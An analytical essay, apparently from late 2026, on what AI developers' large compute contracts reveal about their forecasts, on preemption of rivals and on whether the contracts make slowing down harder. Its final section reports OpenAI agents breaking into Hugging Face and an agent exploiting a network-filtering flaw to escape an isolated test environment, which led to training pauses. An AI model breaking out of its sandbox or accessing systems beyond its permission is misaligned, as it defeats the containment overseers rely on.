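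The oil and gas companies Total and Chevron each reserved part of the terminal for 20 years from 2009. Each owed about $125 million a year in monthly fees, adjusted for inflation, whether or not it used the terminal. Over 20 years, each company owed at least $2.5 billion.

The shortage never came because drillers had learned to extract gas from shale rock, and US production rose so much that importing LNG made little sense. Cheniere added equipment to liquefy American gas and sent out its first export cargo in early 2016, according to its *Shareholder Letter*. By early 2022 it had exported more than 2,000 cargoes from Sabine Pass and a second site in Texas.

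The import contracts lasted longer than the need for them. In 2012 Total agreed in effect to sublet nearly all of its reserved capacity to Cheniere's export business once the fifth export unit was complete. Chevron kept its contract until June 2022, when it agreed to pay a lump sum, which Cheniere put at $765 million, to end it.

With about seven years left at $125 million a year, Chevron still owed roughly $875 million before inflation, so its payment covered about 87% of the remaining fees. Paying years early would explain most of the discount. US gas pipelines in the 1980s settled claims against them for 15 to 54 cents on the dollar. The pipelines were in financial trouble and Chevron was not, so Cheniere had little reason to accept less.

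Leaving may also have cost Chevron more than $765 million. In the same announcement, Chevron agreed to buy about 2 million tonnes of LNG a year from Cheniere for around 15 years, half of it conditional on a new plant, according to Cyprus Shipping News. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chevron accepted worse terms on those purchases in return for its exit. The exit also needed the consent of some of Cheniere's lenders, according to LNG Prime's *Cheniere pens long-term LNG supply deals with Chevron*.

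These contracts would have passed the early tests. The payments were firm, the promises held for more than a decade, and the buyers bore the losses themselves, so the signal-value rule would have applied little or no discount. The buyers also knew the gas business as well as anyone. An analyst would have concluded correctly that Total and Chevron took the risk of a shortage seriously, but a forecast based on their belief would still have been wrong. A credible commitment shows that the buyer is sincere, but not whether the buyer has failed to foresee a change such as the shale boom.

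The companies may have signed these contracts without thinking a shortage was likely. If a shortage would have made each company's access worth $500 million a year, a 25% chance of one would have justified a fee of $125 million a year, because companies of this size could easily absorb the loss if no shortage came. Such a contract is insurance against a shortage and doesn't show that the company expected to need imports.

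### Ship owners who forget their rivals

Shipping shows how a whole industry can overbuild even when nobody misjudges demand by much. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, 2015) studies dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. When ships earned a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered more, but ships bought in those periods tended to earn poor returns.

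Greenwood and Hanson argue that shipowners expect high demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response to the same high prices. New ships take a year or more to arrive, so owners see the full effect of everyone's orders only when it is too late to cancel. Low returns after a boom could also mean that investors knowingly accepted less, but in Greenwood and Hanson's model, modest errors in expectations are enough to produce large swings.

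Suppose ten owners correctly see room for 30 more ships. Each keeps ordering until its own order, plus what it expects from the other nine, adds up to 30. If each owner expects its rivals to order only half as much as they really will, each orders about 5.5 ships, and the industry ends up with about 55.

Compute buyers could make the same mistake, and one way to check is to add up the revenue they all need. Anthropic's contracts require about $200 billion of revenue a year on average from late 2027 through 2030. OpenAI's plan to spend $600 billion on compute through 2030 averages $120 billion a year, which would need about $207 billion of revenue if compute took the same 58% share as at Anthropic. Together, the two companies would need more than $400 billion a year. In Amodei's slowest plausible case, the whole industry earns only the low hundreds of billions by 2028. The two plans could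 not both succeed that year in that case unless OpenAI's payments fall mostly in 2029 and 2030, so this is only a warning sign.

### What carries over to compute

Fiber capacity was scarce in 1997, when the fiber boom began, just as compute was in 2026, when suppliers were sold out and chip rents were rising. The strongest argument against comparing AI with fiber contrasts the 2026 scarcity with the dark fiber of 2002, but 1997 is the better year to compare. Equipment makers and local telephone companies could not keep up with demand then, and Odlyzko's correspondents recalled that the shortage itself held traffic down. O'Dell expected demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. The shortage encouraged companies to build the capacity that ended it. High rents in 2026 are good evidence of demand that year but little evidence about 2029, when many of the chips now on order will be running.

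Compute buyers have much better measurements of demand than fiber builders had. Nobody published reliable figures for internet traffic, so a false growth rate could survive for years, whereas Anthropic reports its revenue in audited accounts. The arithmetic that exposed the traffic claim also shows that Anthropic's revenue growth must slow sharply, as internet traffic growth did after 1996. Revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, and three more years at that pace would take it from $68 billion to $68 trillion, well above the world's wage bill of about $50 trillion. But if revenue only doubled each year, as internet traffic did, it would still grow much faster than the 45% a year that Anthropic's signed contracts require.

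The fiber bust also shows that revenue can be delayed when it depends on what others do. Owners of long-distance networks had to wait for local broadband, much as AI developers have to wait for large companies to adopt their tools.

Building too early is more expensive for compute than for fiber because chips lose value much faster. A fiber strand laid in 1999 could sit unused for seven years and then carry more data than its builders had planned, because the equipment at each end had improved. If a chip's rental value falls by 25% a year, only 13% of that value is left after seven idle years. Odlyzko noticed a related problem with undersea cables, which carriers sold in 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer would need about ten times the capacity within three years, so the contract was useful for only about three.

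Most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips, which age faster than the rest of it. For the sites that will house Anthropic's leased chips, lenders have agreed to provide up to $34.5 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for the buildings, so chips account for roughly 70% of the borrowing. The buildings and their grid connections are more like fiber routes because they last for decades and are hard to replace. A supplier that leaves a building empty until demand returns is in much the same position as a carrier with unused fiber.

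Because chips age faster than fiber, a glut of them should clear sooner. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity it needs, stops building, and sees demand grow by 40% a year. With fiber, which barely wears out, demand would catch up with capacity in about two years. With chips, if a quarter became obsolete each year, it would take about 13 months. Fast aging also leaves less for later buyers. The companies that bought bankrupt fiber networks got strands they could use for decades, while a buyer of a failed AI data center would get a good building, a valuable power connection and a few years of work from old chips.

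## Telling a forecast from a move against rivals

Inferring a developer's forecast from its compute order assumes that it plans to use the compute. A developer may also reserve capacity early to deter rivals or leave them short, which economists call preemption. It could then place a large order without expecting much more demand or faster AI progress, and an analyst who inferred its forecast from the order would overestimate its expectations for both.

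### How a signed contract can scare off a rival

In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that established companies keep newcomers out when they have enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible, so a newcomer cannot expect the company to undo the investment. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1979; journal version 1980) argued that an established company can use its earlier investments to influence how a newcomer expects it to respond to entry.

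Suppose a developer sells an AI service for $3 a unit, each unit needs $2 of compute, and a price war with a new rival would push the price down to $1.50. If the developer buys compute as it needs it, it would lose 50 cents on every unit in a price war, so it would probably back down and the rival can safely enter. If the developer has signed a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $2 either way, so selling at $1.50 is better than selling nothing. The rival would still have to pay $2 for its own compute, so it has good reason to stay out.

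The threat of a price war works only if the developer has no better use for the capacity it reserved. If it could sublet for $1.80, it would do that rather than sell at $1.50, and the rival could enter. Chips were easy to sublet in late 2026, so reserving them was a poor way to make this threat. Reserving chips could still hurt rivals more directly, by taking chips they needed.

In Spence's model, some of the capacity that deters a rival may sit idle. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, attributes that result to a threat the company would not carry out. In Dixit's model, the rival would not believe such a threat, so the company builds only capacity it would use. Later models found a role for idle capacity when demand is growing (Robles, 2000, *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*) and when companies need time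 to build (Deneckere and Faith, 2000, *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*). Both conditions hold in AI, so whether data centers are full or empty does not settle whether a company built them to deter rivals.

An early compute order could be a move against rivals even if its size is ordinary. In *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015), the established company keeps a rival out by investing sooner. But a developer that merely feared a shortage would order early too.

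### Contracts that block a cheaper competitor

Aghion and Bolton (1987) modeled a contract that keeps a competitor out without relying on spare capacity. Suppose a developer values a unit of compute at $100. Its current cloud provider can supply the unit at a cost of $50, and a new provider may enter with a cost equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

Without a contract, the new cloud wins the sale whenever its cost is below $50, which happens half the time. The developer then pays about $50, and otherwise pays its current cloud $100. Suppose the developer instead agrees in advance to pay its current cloud $75, or a $50 fee if it leaves. It will leave only for a price below $25, so the new cloud can win only if its cost is below $25.

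| | No contract | Contract with a $50 exit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new cloud wins | 50% | 25% |
| Developer's average gain | $25 | $25 |
| Current cloud's average profit | $25 | $31.25 |

The developer loses nothing by signing, and the current cloud gains. New clouds with costs between $25 and $50 lose, because they are cheaper than the current cloud but cannot cover the fee.

The three companies could often do better by renegotiating. If a new cloud had costs of $40, switching the developer to it would save $10, which the three could share if the current cloud accepted a smaller fee. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that renegotiation alone eliminates Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns when the parties also invest. Compute suppliers invest heavily, so the concern applies to them.

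A take-or-pay minimum resembles a very large exit fee. Anthropic's minimums with Google and Amazon give it little reason to move that spending to a cheaper cloud, which hurts new clouds. The minimums do much less harm to OpenAI, unless Google or Amazon runs out of capacity to sell.

A supplier can also exclude competitors by signing up enough customers. In *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), a newcomer needs at least 15 of 100 customers to operate efficiently, so a monopolist can keep it out by signing 86 to exclusive agreements. Each customer signs because it expects the others to sign, which would leave it with no alternative supplier anyway. A developer could similarly try to exclude a rival by reserving 86 of every 100 chips when the rival needs 15 to train a competitive model. This would cost far more than signing exclusive agreements, because the developer would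 have to pay for the chips, and it would work only until manufacturers increased production.

### Two developers with unchanged forecasts

A race to reserve capacity can start without any news about AI. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a modest reservation and a heavy one. In the table, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B reserves modestly | B reserves heavily |
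|---|---|---|
| A reserves modestly | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A reserves heavily | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B reserves modestly, A earns 60 by reserving heavily and 50 by reserving modestly. If B reserves heavily, A earns 10 by doing the same and nothing otherwise. A should therefore reserve heavily whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up earning 10, although each would have earned 50 if both had reserved modestly.

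Two developers can reserve more compute to compete with each other even though neither has changed its forecast of AI progress. If a heavy reservation were twice the size of a modest one, an outsider who inferred demand from the orders would wrongly double the estimate.

A gains 10 points by reserving heavily, whether B reserves modestly or heavily, but the reason differs. In the first case A takes B's business, which is preemption, and in the second it protects itself from being left with nothing. Both are racing pressure, and an outsider sees the same order in either case.

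Small changes to the payoffs change how a developer should respond to a rival's order.

| Change to the example | Best answer to a modest rival | Best answer to a heavy rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Heavy | Heavy |
| If both reserve heavily, each loses 10 on unused capacity | Heavy | Modest |
| Reserving heavily against a modest rival earns 45 instead of 60 | Modest | Heavy |

In the middle row, whoever commits first wins, because the other developer does better to hold back. One developer's large order provokes another only in the last row, where the second developer is defending itself. An order that follows a rival's is therefore better evidence of fear than of an attempt to shut anyone out.

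### Preemption was rare in chemicals

*Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) uses case studies and statistical models of investment to examine whether established producers of 38 chemical products built excess capacity early to keep others out. They rarely did, and they invested in much the same way as newcomers.

A search for excess capacity could miss the kind of preemption Dixit described, in which the plants are full. The similarity between established producers and newcomers is stronger evidence against preemption, since a newcomer has no position to protect. Chemicals may be a poor guide to the market for chips, where supply is limited and reserving chips can leave a rival short even if it doesn't scare the rival off. Still, the study is a good reason to assume that a large order is for use until specific evidence suggests otherwise.

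A companion study, Lieberman's *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), covered 39 products. In industries with few producers, established companies invested faster after a newcomer arrived but cut back when another established company expanded. This cutback matches the middle row of the table above. If AI developers behaved the same way, a large order by OpenAI would lead Anthropic to order less.

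### Signs that separate the motives

Economists measure the strategic part of an investment against a benchmark, which slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) define as the amount a company would choose if its rival never saw the investment. Anything beyond that amount is meant to influence the rival. Outsiders cannot observe this benchmark for a compute buyer, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

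| Sign | What it can establish | How scarcity alone could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An order soon after a rival's announcement | The buyer reacted to the rival, if talks began after the announcement | The rival's order leaves less capacity, so everyone else hurries |
| Capacity beyond any plausible use | The buyer wanted something besides serving its own customers and research | Buyers ask for extra because they expect to receive only part of it |
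| An exclusivity clause | Someone wanted to restrict other companies, since the clause adds no capacity | A buyer may demand it to protect its place in the queue |
| Idle chips while others pay high rents | The owner gives up income to keep the chips | Chips may be waiting for power or cooling |
| Resold capacity | The owner is not hoarding that capacity now | High rents make reselling attractive |

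Idle capacity alone is weak evidence of a move against rivals. *Chronic Excess Capacity in U.S. Industry* (1986) reports that most American industries had more capacity than they needed, for reasons such as the fixed cost of running a plant at all. Idle chips during a shortage are stronger evidence because they are expensive to leave unused. At the $3.33 per chip per hour in SpaceX's share filing, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner about $2.9 billion a year in lost rent.

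### What executives have said about rivals

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes this as the optimists' case and argues that fear of rivals keeps the spending going. If the winners take most of the market, slowing down means betting that AI will bring a smaller change than competitors believe.

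Pichai's remark fits either motive, because a company with no rivals could say the same thing. Under the newsvendor rule, a buyer that would earn $4 on a used unit and lose 50 cents on an idle one should order up to the 89th percentile of its demand forecast. A shortage strengthens the case for a large order, since a company that orders too little cannot easily buy more later.

Dubach's example of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is somewhat better evidence of rivalry. Zuckerberg acknowledged in September 2025 that AI could be in a bubble, and Meta spent $72 billion anyway. But a company that thinks a bubble and an enormous success are both possible could sensibly spend that much to be ready for the success.

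In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei called Anthropic's compute buying "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Anthropic clearly watches its rivals, although fear of bankruptcy kept it from simply matching them. Amodei also suggested that some competitors had not thought their spending through and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool." The accusation comes from a competitor, but a large order may indeed reflect neither a careful forecast nor a strategy.

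OpenAI made the comparison more directly in a memo to investors in April 2026. The subject line was "Compute is the ballgame," according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI said it planned to have 30 GW by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic would have only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI would have had little need to estimate Anthropic's capacity if it cared only about its own demand.

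The memo is weaker evidence about why OpenAI placed its orders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that it went out after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, but OpenAI had already found more than 8 GW by then. The memo was also written for investors, which gave OpenAI a strong incentive to present its spending as an advantage. And OpenAI could plausibly use 30 GW. Under the earlier assumptions for 100 GW, that capacity would require about $520 billion to $780 billion of annual revenue, eight to eleven times Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026. That is very ambitious, but Anthropic's revenue had recently grown about 13-fold in roughly a year.

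To deter rivals, a buyer also needs a commitment that they can see and that it cannot undo. OpenAI's gigawatt targets are easy to see, but its retreat from the Abilene expansion showed that it could abandon such plans. Anthropic's minimum cloud purchases are binding, but outsiders learned the exit terms only when the company had to disclose them in the filing for its share sale. Neither company's commitments look designed mainly to deter rivals.

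### Suppliers that sell to both sides

No exclusivity clause is publicly known in the developers' current compute deals, and suppliers' dealings with both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that such clauses are uncommon. Amazon's cloud has contracts of more than $100 billion with each of them. Broadcom backs the debt on Anthropic's chips and is developing custom chips with OpenAI. AMD gave OpenAI rights to its shares in return for purchases of up to 6 GW, then agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 GW and invest up to $5 billion in it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

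The same article shows why it is hard to tell which company is following the other. OpenAI was announcing a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia and reportedly negotiating for Nvidia to guarantee as much as $250 billion of debt for a 10 GW site in Ohio. Deals of that size take months to arrange, so neither company can have begun its talks in response to the other's announcement. Both were also short of compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train," which is hard to reconcile with stockpiling idle chips.

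### OpenAI's memory agreements

The strongest accusation of hoarding concerns memory chips. AI processors need large amounts of DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, including a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix make most DRAM, on silicon disks called wafers.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Samsung and SK Hynix would expand production for its Stargate data centers, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That could be about 40% of the world's output, according to *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* (Tom's Hardware).

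Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, estimated that OpenAI would need 3 million wafers for 10 GW of data centers, while a year at the target rate would supply 10.8 million. Burch suggested that OpenAI might be cornering memory to keep people from running AI models on their own phones and laptops, because doing so would reduce demand for its cloud services.

Burch's estimate of need is higher than its own inputs imply. It counts half a wafer for each of six million processors, but half a wafer is enough for a circuit board with two of them. The right figure is 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of a year's supply, which makes the apparent excess larger.

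Treating the target as a purchase is the more serious mistake. *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (Reuters, 2025) reported that the agreements were letters of intent, and *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the 900,000 figure as a production target. Burch expected the companies to reach that rate only around 2029, when OpenAI plans to have far more than 10 GW. At half a wafer per board, 30 GW would need 4.5 million wafers, or 42% of a year's supply at the target rate. Newer chips tend to carry more memory, which would further narrow the gap between OpenAI's needs and the target.

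A motive to hurt rivals is also doubtful. OpenAI cannot withhold wafers it has not bought, and a shortage makes its own data centers more expensive. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to more expensive types.

A letter of intent can still affect rivals if suppliers believe it. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the letters pushed up prices and led manufacturers to favor data centers. Micron, the third large memory maker, closed its consumer brand in December 2025. But Micron had raised prices by 30% in September, before OpenAI signed anything, so the letters at most worsened a shortage that had already begun.

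The shortage clearly did not depend on OpenAI alone, although The Deep Dive also suggested that it might have rested on demand that never fully appeared. By November 2026, after OpenAI had dropped several projects, Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK hynix's output through 2029 was effectively accounted for, if volumes still under negotiation are included. SK hynix said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some of those requests are probably inflated, because a buyer that expects to get half of what it asks for has a reason to ask for double.

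Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met both companies while OpenAI was looking for more memory. Neither announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. He would not have needed to go if OpenAI had already locked up 40% of the world's memory supply.

### When the supplier insists on the long contract

Suppliers demanded many of the largest memory commitments. They want protection against an AI downturn, as Chris Bryant explained in a 2026 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Micron has agreements of roughly five years covering at least $100 billion of revenue, and the storage company Sandisk has agreements with three customers covering at least $42 billion. Samsung indicated it might reserve up to 70% of its capacity for customers with long-term contracts. Buyers typically back these contracts with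 deposits or guarantees, which makes leaving expensive.

The length and firmness of such a contract are mostly evidence of the supplier's bargaining power. When they have a choice, Microsoft and Amazon commit less firmly. Both said they could slow their spending if demand weakened, and Bryant notes that the big cloud companies avoid buying too many processors far in advance. A company trying to deprive its rivals of compute would presumably lock up processors too, which are usually the most expensive items in a data center.

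Some announced totals combine different kinds of agreement and need to be broken down. In July 2026 a South Korean official announced $950 billion of memory agreements with American technology companies. Of that, $200 billion was a memorandum of understanding between Samsung and Broadcom, and the rest was a planned five-year agreement for SK hynix to supply companies including Nvidia, according to AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026). The deals show that OpenAI's letters had not given it exclusive use of either supplier.

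A contract can leave rivals short even if the buyer never intended it. If Samsung reserved 70% of its capacity for one buyer, all the others would have to share the remaining 30%, and a small developer without a deposit would struggle to buy memory. Forecasters should therefore separate the buyer's motive, which determines how much the order reveals about expected demand, from the effect on competitors, which can add to racing pressure whatever the motive.

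### Renting chips to a competitor

The clearest evidence against hoarding is that SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. An owner determined to hold rivals back would have kept the chips and given up billions of dollars in rent.

The rentals do not show why the company bought so many chips. It may have overestimated its own needs, planned from the start to rent chips out, or hoped to outbuild its competitors and then found that renting them out paid better. Scarcity makes renting them out attractive in all three cases, because rivals will pay so much.

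SpaceXAI can also end Anthropic's agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. If it reclaimed the capacity during a shortage and immediately used it for its own models, that would fit a change in its forecast or a move against Anthropic equally well. If it left the chips idle, a move against Anthropic would be much harder to rule out.

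## Judging whether a contract makes it harder to slow down

Whatever a developer's reasons for signing a compute contract, it owes the payments afterward, and they may change how it weighs a slowdown. A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop paying when it stops work. One with firm commitments cannot. The difference between them is the lock-in:

lock-in = payments owed for the capacity a slowdown frees up − what the developer recovers from that capacity

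Suppose a developer owes $100 million a day, half of it for chips that train models, and it pauses training. It moves $30 million worth of those chips to serving customers and earns at least their cost. It sublets another $10 million worth at 70% of the rent, and the last $10 million worth sits idle. The developer recovers $37 million of the $50 million, so its lock-in is $13 million a day.

People who think compute contracts prolong the race expect the effect to be large. They argue that developers will keep using prepaid chips because running them costs little extra, that fixed bills force developers to keep their models competitive, and that lenders and shareholders will resist delay.

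### Prepaid chips in a shortage and in a glut

Under a take-or-pay contract, another training run adds almost nothing to the bill. Suppose a run needs $100 million of compute and the developer expects the result to be worth $60 million. A developer paying by the hour would skip the run, but one that already owes the $100 million would go ahead, because otherwise it gets nothing for its money.

That comparison leaves out the other uses of the chips. If the developer could earn $90 million by subletting them or serving more customers, the $60 million run would be a waste even though the compute is prepaid. Such uses were easy to find in late 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that is turning customers away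 can serve them with any chips it frees up from training.

The argument gets much stronger in a glut, when a developer has neither customers nor tenants for its spare chips. The owner of a coal-fired power plant can face a similar situation, because it often buys coal under a take-or-pay contract. Say the coal costs $20 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, other running costs are $5, and the electricity sells for $18. Running the plant loses $7. But if the owner must pay for the coal anyway, running the plant recovers $13, so it keeps the plant on. If it could resell the coal for $15, it would do better to switch the plant off.

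Some US utilities kept coal plants running in this way when cheaper electricity was available. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2018 that this cost customers about $1 billion a year. Take-or-pay contracts were only part of the reason. Shutting down and restarting a coal plant is slow and expensive, and a regulated utility can usually pass its fuel costs on to customers. Many coal contracts also lasted only a few years, so a utility that kept signing new ones was choosing to renew its commitment.

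Indonesia's state electricity company, PLN, had much longer contracts, typically 25 years or more, under which it paid private coal plants for being available whether or not it took their power. Demand on the main Java-Bali grid then grew more slowly than planners had expected. In 2017 the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favors moving away from coal, estimated that each idle gigawatt would cost PLN about $3 billion over the life of a contract.

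These contracts made cleaner power look expensive. Suppose a coal plant charges 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for its availability and 3 cents for fuel, while a new solar farm charges 5 cents. Solar is cheaper than coal's full price of 7 cents, but PLN owes the 4 cents either way, so buying solar would cost it 5 cents and save only 3 cents on fuel. PLN later restricted rooftop solar while it had a surplus. Indonesia's cap on the price that power plants paid for coal was another obstacle to cleaner power.

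PLN had almost nowhere else to sell its surplus, whereas an AI developer in 2026 had many options for reselling unused compute. Prepaid chips therefore did little to discourage a pause in 2026, but the same contracts could discourage one in 2029 if chips become plentiful. Subletting can also undermine a pause made for safety, because the tenants most willing to pay are often rival developers, who may use the chips to train their own models.

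### Bills that need growing revenue

Fixed costs helped Anthropic while its sales were rising. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. The prospectus attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had reserved in advance.

If a slowdown held Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year until October 2027, its $70.7 billion of obligations for the year would equal 104% of its revenue. To break even on average from then through 2030, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by almost 80% a year, compared with about 45% a year if growth had never stopped.

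Staying solvent would be much easier than breaking even. If other costs took a third of revenue, Anthropic would draw about $25 billion from its $213 billion of savings during the flat year. Its money would then last until the end of 2030 if revenue grew about 17% a year. That would leave no savings for the $449 billion due from 2031 onward, so lenders would object long before then. A year without growth would be painful for Anthropic but possible under its contracts.

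A compute contract should not affect a rational developer's decision to slow down as long as the developer can pay, because it owes the money either way. Suppose a developer would earn $80 billion if it slowed down and $110 billion if it didn't, but estimates that a rushed model would cause $40 billion in damage, most of it years away. Slowing down is then worth $80 billion, compared with $70 billion for not slowing down. A $70 billion compute bill reduces both figures equally, so slowing down is still better by $10 billion.

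The choice changes if the developer owes $90 billion and has no savings. Slowing down would leave it $10 billion short today, while pressing on would leave it with $20 billion after paying the bill, with the damage coming later. A reserve of $10 billion would let it slow down again. Fixed bills therefore cause lock-in mainly when a developer is close to being unable to pay them, and the same contract makes slowing down harder as savings run out.

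Revenue can also keep growing during a slowdown, because large companies are still adopting the existing models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company's share sale. Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter was still 47% higher. This is weak evidence because the suspension may have covered only a small part of that quarter, but withdrawing a product should hurt sales sooner than delaying the next one would.

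The greater danger is that rivals release better models during the delay. That danger exists with or without compute contracts.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives investors little reason to expect voluntary delay. Mowshowitz interpreted it to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. The risk factors Forlini quoted instead concern a compute shortage that would hold back new models. They include the possibility that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, since all three also sell AI products.

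### Lenders, shareholders and stranded power plants

Lenders earn the same interest no matter when the next model arrives, so they do not gain from speed. They would have reason to object to a slowdown long enough to drain Anthropic's savings, but not to a short one.

Shareholders have more to lose from a slowdown. Anthropic was worth just under $1 trillion after it raised $65 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. If a slowdown delayed all of Anthropic's profits by a year, the company would lose 13% of its value, or about $130 billion, assuming investors require a 15% yearly return. That is nearly twice the $70.7 billion of obligations due in the same year. Most of the pressure from shareholders would therefore remain even if Anthropic had no compute contracts.

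A slowdown could also reduce Anthropic's funding. If Anthropic delayed a model and took less capacity, it could miss the revenue and computing targets attached to the $35 billion of further funding that Google and Amazon have agreed to provide. (Google's part could also fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering.) The $35 billion is about a sixth of Anthropic's savings, so losing it would hurt but would not be decisive. The two suppliers have limited influence as shareholders. The preferred shares they bought in 2026 carry no votes, and the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each can waive its own cap.

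*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who in a listed company keeps the authority to stop work on the next model, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it. A company could easily hide or skip a pause on an unreleased model. Shareholders who would lose $130 billion from a year's delay have a reason to prefer leaders who would skip it.

US electricity reforms show how investors respond when a policy threatens assets they have already paid for. In the 1990s, several states decided to let customers choose their electricity supplier. Utilities had built expensive nuclear plants and signed costly power-purchase contracts under the old rules, and argued that they could not recover these costs at market prices. Estimates of these stranded costs ranged from about $10 billion to $500 billion, depending heavily on assumptions about future electricity prices. The rating agency Moody's put them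 at about $135 billion in 1995.

Customers paid much of the cost. In 1996 FERC's Order 888 let utilities charge wholesale customers who left for another supplier. States added charges that households and businesses owed even if they switched suppliers. Pennsylvania allowed PECO, the Philadelphia utility, to collect $5.26 billion this way over about 12 years.

California froze retail rates in 1996, expecting them to stay above the wholesale price of power, and let its utilities use the difference to recover their stranded costs. When wholesale prices soared in 2000, utilities had to sell power for less than it cost them. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy the next year.

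In these states, investors did not stop the reforms, but they were paid for accepting them. Compute investors would find that harder to arrange, because Anthropic's customers can leave, while a utility could bill customers who had no other way to connect to the grid. If a government ordered AI developers to slow down, investors would probably ask the government for compensation instead. If a developer slowed down voluntarily, the cost would fall on its own savings and shareholders.

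### What stopped during OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026, which gives a small test of these arguments. It announced the first pause on August 18, after the pause had taken place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused because its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and because early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

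The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in an isolated test environment used a flaw in the environment's network filtering to reach a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. On October 1, it resumed reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause therefore lasted at most 12 days, even counting from the incident.

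| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, before August 18 | At most 12 days, ending October 1 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool-using internal work with the newest models |
| What stayed on hold afterward | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | The run involved in the incident, which OpenAI abandoned for a new one |
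| What kept running | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models |
| What OpenAI disclosed about cost | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | "A real competitive cost" |

OpenAI has not put a dollar figure on either pause, but a rough ceiling is possible. It had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If that had doubled by September 2026, all of it would cost about $100 million to $160 million a day at Amodei's price per gigawatt, or $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion over 12 days. The actual waste was much smaller, because the pause did not affect ChatGPT, which uses a large part of the capacity.

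OpenAI used some of the freed-up chips for other work. In mid-August, around the time of the first pause, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The count treats small and large experiments alike, so it doesn't show that OpenAI used as much compute as before, but researchers still had plenty to do after the largest runs stopped. OpenAI also gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure systems.

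OpenAI's new safeguards may use more compute than the pauses. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Stopping all work for 12 days loses 3.3% of a year's compute, and monitoring would use more than that over a year if the monitored work made up more than about a sixth of the company's total. Monitoring costs little extra for a developer with spare prepaid capacity, but it displaces paying customers or research when chips are short.

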